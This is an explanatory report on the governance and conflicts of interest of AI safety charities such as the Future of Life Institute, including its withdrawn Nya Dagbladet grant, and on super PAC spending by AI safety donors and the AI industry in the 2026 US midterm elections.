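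A donor can keep some control by paying in instalments, as Elon Musk did with his first gift to FLI, or by restricting the gift to a stated purpose. But instalments make it harder to plan, and a purpose can go out of date. If Buterin had reserved most of his gift for biological and nuclear risks in 2021, FLI would have had less to spend on AI after ChatGPT came out.

### When decision-makers have other interests

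FLI doesn't accept money from governments or AI companies, which protects it from the pressure they could exert as funders. But it also avoids the reports and inspections that usually come with government grants. The rule doesn't prevent FLI's directors from having ties to AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute lists its directors as Aguirre, Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. Krakovna has worked as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, which FLI grades in its AI Safety Index. Tallinn has given money to FLI, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first big funding round, an investment that could now be worth a great deal. FLI mentions his donations on its finances page, but not that investment.

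If FLI's board had to choose between campaigning for safety tests and campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, a director with Anthropic shares would have a financial reason to prefer the tests, whether or not it affected his vote. Anthropic could probably operate under the tests, which might even burden weaker competitors more, but a ban would threaten its whole business.

FLI's record gives little sign that Tallinn's investment has softened its position. It campaigns for the ban, and it asks research fellows who join Anthropic to give away half their pay. Anthropic ranks first in the AI Safety Index, but outside experts assigned the grades. Tallinn has only one of five votes.

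The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) requires a director to tell the board about any personal, professional or financial interest that might influence his judgement, or appear to. He may explain himself, but must then leave while the others decide whether a conflict exists. If they find one, he also misses the final discussion and vote on the matter.

The policy works better for contracts than for campaigns. Its examples are about pay and business deals, and it requires the board to consider whether a "transaction" is fair and the best available, but a decision to campaign for a ban isn't a transaction. Directors also sign a yearly form, but it covers only deals involving FLI and any organisation they run, own or work for that has a relationship with FLI. A director might therefore never have to list ordinary shares in an AI company, though the general duty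 to disclose a possible conflict should still apply.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also depends heavily on judgement. It lists typical conflicts and relies on directors and managers to recognise similar ones.

The Center for AI Safety had a more public dispute in 2024, when its Action Fund was sponsoring SB 1047. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models, and critics argued that he stood to profit from the outside audits the bill would require. That July he announced he would give up his shares.

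There's no good evidence that Hendrycks supported the bill for money, and he had warned about AI risk long before the company existed. Giving up his shares was a stronger remedy than recusing himself from a vote, because it removed the financial incentive. But he did it only after critics had linked the shares to the bill, and by then opponents could easily argue that the bill's sponsors stood to profit from it.

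### The Nya Dagbladet grant

In 2022 FLI came close to funding a foundation run by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish website. Expo, a Swedish group that investigates racism and the far right, calls the site pro-Nazi. The chief editor had questioned the facts of the Holocaust in an editorial, and another editor had urged readers to vote for a violent neo-Nazi group.

Tegmark signed a letter promising the foundation $100,000 once it had registered. When a county official doubted that the foundation could survive on its starting funds of about $9,500, the chief editor replied that an American foundation had approved a large grant. The letter went into the county's files, where Expo found it.

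The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) explains what went wrong. FLI's grant process had seven steps:

1. Receive the proposal.
2. Evaluate and vet it.
3. Decide to make a grant.
4. Tell the applicant.
5. Investigate the applicant further.
6. Send a binding contract.
7. Pay.

FLI at first took the website for a right-of-centre paper that criticised the establishment and opposed stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. The proposal passed the fourth step in August. In November, during the fifth step, FLI found that the website endorsed "ethnopluralism", the idea that ethnic groups should live apart. It rejected the application and paid nothing.

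FLI says it rejected the proposal a month before Expo first contacted it. If so, its own checks worked, though late. A dated copy of the rejection would confirm the timing. FLI's first response to Expo was much less convincing. Tegmark wrote, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." FLI had never sent a contract, but his answer did not mention the letter he had signed. FLI's lawyers later contacted Expo, and FLI published its full explanation five days after Expo's article. FLI attributed the delay partly to the death of Tegmark's mother on the day Expo got in touch.

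Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had also written for the website. Tegmark told VICE World News that his brother wasn't paid for that work and would have received nothing from the grant. The connection could still have made FLI less careful. Tegmark was one of three people on its grants team. FLI's conflict policy, adopted 13 months later, covers apparent conflicts as well as actual ones, so in a similar case today he would probably have to disclose the connection and let others decide.

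After the scandal, FLI promised to collect more information about unfamiliar applicants, including their staff and history, before moving to the later steps. It also promised more internal review, with outside reviewers "in appropriate cases". The first change addresses the main mistake, promising money before checking who would get it. The second is weaker because FLI decides which cases get outside review. Someone who knew Swedish politics would probably have found the problem with an hour's reading.

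### Who can stop a bad decision?

Different people can catch different mistakes, and few of them can do anything about a lawful strategy that they think is wrong.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Set conditions, pay in instalments or stop giving | They have little power after an unconditional gift |
| Directors | Change the strategy, reject a grant or replace the chief executive | FLI's directors are all founders |
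| Auditors | Check whether the accounts are accurate | They don't judge whether the spending was wise |
| The IRS and state attorneys general | Punish illegal lobbying or misuse of a charity's money | They can't act just because a campaign is foolish |
| Grantees | Refuse money or criticise the funder | Many of them need another grant |
| Journalists and the public | Read tax returns and other records, and ask questions | They can embarrass a charity but not overrule it |

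The Nya Dagbladet case would have been harder to discover in the United States, because an American charity's tax return lists the grants it has paid but not those it promised and then withdrew. Journalists found this withdrawn grant because the applicant had to deal with a Swedish county office whose files are open to the public.

FLI's partners have some influence that doesn't appear in the table. A union can take its name off a declaration, and FLI would find a teachers' union much harder to replace than a small donor. But partners can threaten to withdraw only from the campaigns they join, and they have no say over the rest of the budget.

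The most useful reform would be to add directors who didn't found FLI, don't work for it and have no financial interest in AI companies. Two such directors couldn't outvote the five founders, but they could ask awkward questions before FLI committed to a campaign. FLI could also publish a short yearly list of the conflicts its directors had declared and the votes they had missed. Its policy already requires the board to record both in its minutes, so the list would take little extra work.

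## Why has money for AI safety moved into elections?

Donors who worry about AI began paying for election advertisements mainly because the AI industry had done so first. In August 2025, OpenAI's president and several investors backed the launch of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who want light regulation. These donors then set up their own groups and, by their own count, ended up spending more. Many of the candidates they supported won in November 2026, but Democrats in general also did well, so it is hard to tell what the money achieved.

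### From a donor to an advertisement

Charities such as FLI cannot legally support or oppose candidates, so donors who want to influence elections have to give to other kinds of organisation and forgo the tax deduction.

The largest group on the safety side is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). Two former members of Congress launched it in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. It wants AI companies to reveal more about their work and opposes overriding state AI laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

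Public First Action funds three *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates and disclose their donors. Public First is nonpartisan, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans.

1. She gives $100,000 to Public First Action, which doesn't have to publish her name.
2. Public First Action passes the money to Defending Our Values.
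3. Defending Our Values reports the payment to the Federal Election Commission, naming Public First Action as the donor.
4. Defending Our Values buys advertisements for a Republican candidate, without planning them with the candidate's campaign.

The engineer could also give directly to the super PAC, which would then have to name her. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 this way, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also gave directly.

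Elections can't be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity. People usually take this to mean that less than half of its spending can go to elections, though Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* warns that the limit could be much lower. Public First Action therefore needs money for other work too, and Anthropic has given it $40 million that it can't use to influence elections. If it spent $20 million of that on educating the public, the usual reading would let it spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections.

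### What the donors feared

Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who want strict rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. The fund can have an effect even where it spends nothing, because a legislator who sees millions of dollars' worth of advertisements attacking a colleague over an AI bill may decide not to propose one herself.

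Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counteract as much of the industry's spending as he could. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he decided to give because politicians might otherwise feel unable to speak. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, also formed to counter Leading the Future, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

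By this reasoning, election spending on AI safety could succeed even if some of the candidates it supported lost, as long as other politicians felt safe enough to support regulation. But how safe politicians feel is harder to measure than an election result.

### How much each side had

The post-election totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the October totals come from Curi. Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, dobra aporte eleitoral para US$ 40 milhões* (2026) has the fundraising totals for the two largest groups.

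| Group | What the figure covers | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups and individual donors | Spending on federal and other races | Mid-October 2026 | $48m |
| Guardrails Alliance | Raised by its super PAC and 501(c)(4) | Mid-October 2026 | $11.7m |
| Public First Action | Raised, including Anthropic's first $20m | End of June 2026 | $80m |
| Public First | Spent on the midterms, by its own count | After the election | Over $63m |
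| Leading the Future | Raised since August 2025, by its own count | July 2026 | $125m |
| Leading the Future | Spent on the midterms | After the election | At least $54m |

The safety figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The spending totals also depend on what they include. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. But Public First and Leading the Future together claim or report about $117 million. The larger figure probably includes races for state office and payments to other political groups. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills, for Congress.

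Leading the Future also had trouble keeping its donors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million but withdrew a second gift of the same size after protests from OpenAI's staff. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations from July to September. It finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

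### The races where both sides spent

The biggest fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most powerful AI models, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

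The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Hashim and Irwin note that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future's spending may have helped to defeat Bores, but it did not put an opponent of regulation in his place. The result may still have frightened other legislators, but it also brought in money for safety groups. Public First Action told Axios that it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger over the industry's attacks on candidates.

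Both sides also spent money in at least three of November's contests, in Florida, Montana and North Carolina. Sataua gives the sums for Florida and the industry's spending in Montana. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) describes Guardrails Alliance's spending in Montana. The North Carolina figures are from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

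| District | Leading the Future's spending | Safety groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida 25 | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | $857,426 for Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost to Don Davis, a Democrat |
| Montana 1 | $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Part of the $1m or more spent against Flint and a California congressman | Flint lost to Sam Forstag, a Democrat |

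The Democrat won each of the three races, whichever side had supported him. Elsewhere, Public First spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in Alabama's 2nd district and $600,000 opposing one in Colorado's 8th, and both Republicans lost. A national swing towards the Democrats would explain all these results even if the AI advertisements had changed no votes. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

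### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future put much of its money into seats where its candidate was almost certain to win, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that it spent its money better.

Backing safe candidates can greatly improve a group's win rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donation to a safe candidate may still buy goodwill, but it can't have decided the election.

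Losses can be just as misleading, because groups often spend most where they expect a close result. Bores might have lost by more without Public First's $15 million. Advertising can also backfire. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. The nickname may have helped, though Andrews also benefited from the swing against Republicans.

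Money is more likely to decide a primary than a general election, because primary voters can't choose by party and may know little about the candidates. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who helps lead her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her primary in March. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a Public First super PAC supported her with more than $1.6 million. That could well have made the difference, although the close result alone doesn't prove it.

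A winning candidate may also disappoint the people who paid for the advertisements. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Safety groups can be more confident in Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and will now enter the House. But safety groups need far more allies than these two to pass a law, and the industry can block one with fewer.

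Voters also may not have chosen these candidates for their views on AI. Exame reports that the AI committees filled local media with ads about crime and the cost of living that didn't mention AI. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, acknowledged that AI wasn't most voters' first concern. Such ads can help elect a supporter of regulation, but unlike FLI's campaigns, they do little to make people care about AI.

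### Secret donors and Anthropic's gift

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it doesn't publish a list of its donors. In spring 2026, Transformer worked out that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had sent to its super PACs came from anonymous donors. The group had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, which had barred the use of its money in elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others. Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors, though it also funds a 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to name its own.

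Cohen replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but that is a weak defence for a group that wants AI companies to do better than the usual standard. A stronger reply is that the risks differ, since a company that hides a test result might release a dangerous model, while a hidden donor might gain improper influence over a politician. Public First Action could still name large donors who agree to it, which would answer some of the criticism without exposing donors who were promised privacy.

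Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action in February, and many articles, including Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), wrongly described it as election money. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected this until Transformer asked. The mistake probably helped them, because politicians and donors could believe that a rich company was backing Public First Action's election work. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

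The restriction doesn't keep Anthropic's leaders out of the election. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), critics have argued that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors, while the company says its concerns about safety are sincere. The Campaign Legal Center counts both Anthropic's money and that of Leading the Future's backers as industry spending, so the election wasn't simply a contest between companies and their critics. Anthropic's money also gives FLI, which refuses funding from AI companies, a reason to keep its distance from Public First Action.

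### Could AI safety become a Democratic cause?

Safety groups disagree about how closely to work with the Democrats. Public First Action has a super PAC for each party and has supported Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Shaunna Thomas, the director of Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders disagreed with most Americans and that Democrats should step in "boldly".

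Thomas's approach may win elections, but it could make a federal law harder to pass, because the Democrats will still be four votes short in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman made much the same point after the election. He has an interest in discouraging his opponents, but he is right about the number of votes.

Some Democrats fear that Guardrails Alliance, by also opposing Democrats it considers too close to the industry, could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. Public First Action tries to support both parties, and one reader of Transformer complained that it was funding Trump supporters with no real commitment to AI safety and driving away the left by taking sides in bitter primaries. The donors told Curi that party wasn't their main motive, but voters and legislators see only which candidates a group helped.

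### What election money may do to the charities

Nobody seems to have tested whether this spending changes how officials treat research from AI safety charities. *Nature* lost trust by endorsing Biden, which gives some reason to worry. FLI and Redwood haven't endorsed anyone, but the same people often move between research, philanthropy and politics. Curi names Aryan Bhatt of Redwood among the researchers who made political donations. A politician who disliked Redwood's findings on the Hugging Face break-in could point to that donation to avoid discussing them, even though one employee's private gift isn't evidence of the investigation's quality.

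The Trump administration's attacks on AI safety groups are poor evidence of this effect, because they were mostly about effective altruism and would probably have happened without the super PACs.

Election money could also make some officials more willing to listen. Wiener, Rutinel and Foushee already work on AI policy and are likely to want technical advice, while members whom safety groups tried to defeat may refuse to meet anyone connected with those groups. Charities could test for these effects by recording which congressional offices accept their briefings before and after January 2027. Election spending would be a likely cause if only the Republicans whom safety groups had opposed became less willing to meet, but if all Republicans did, Trump's attacks would explain the change at least as well.
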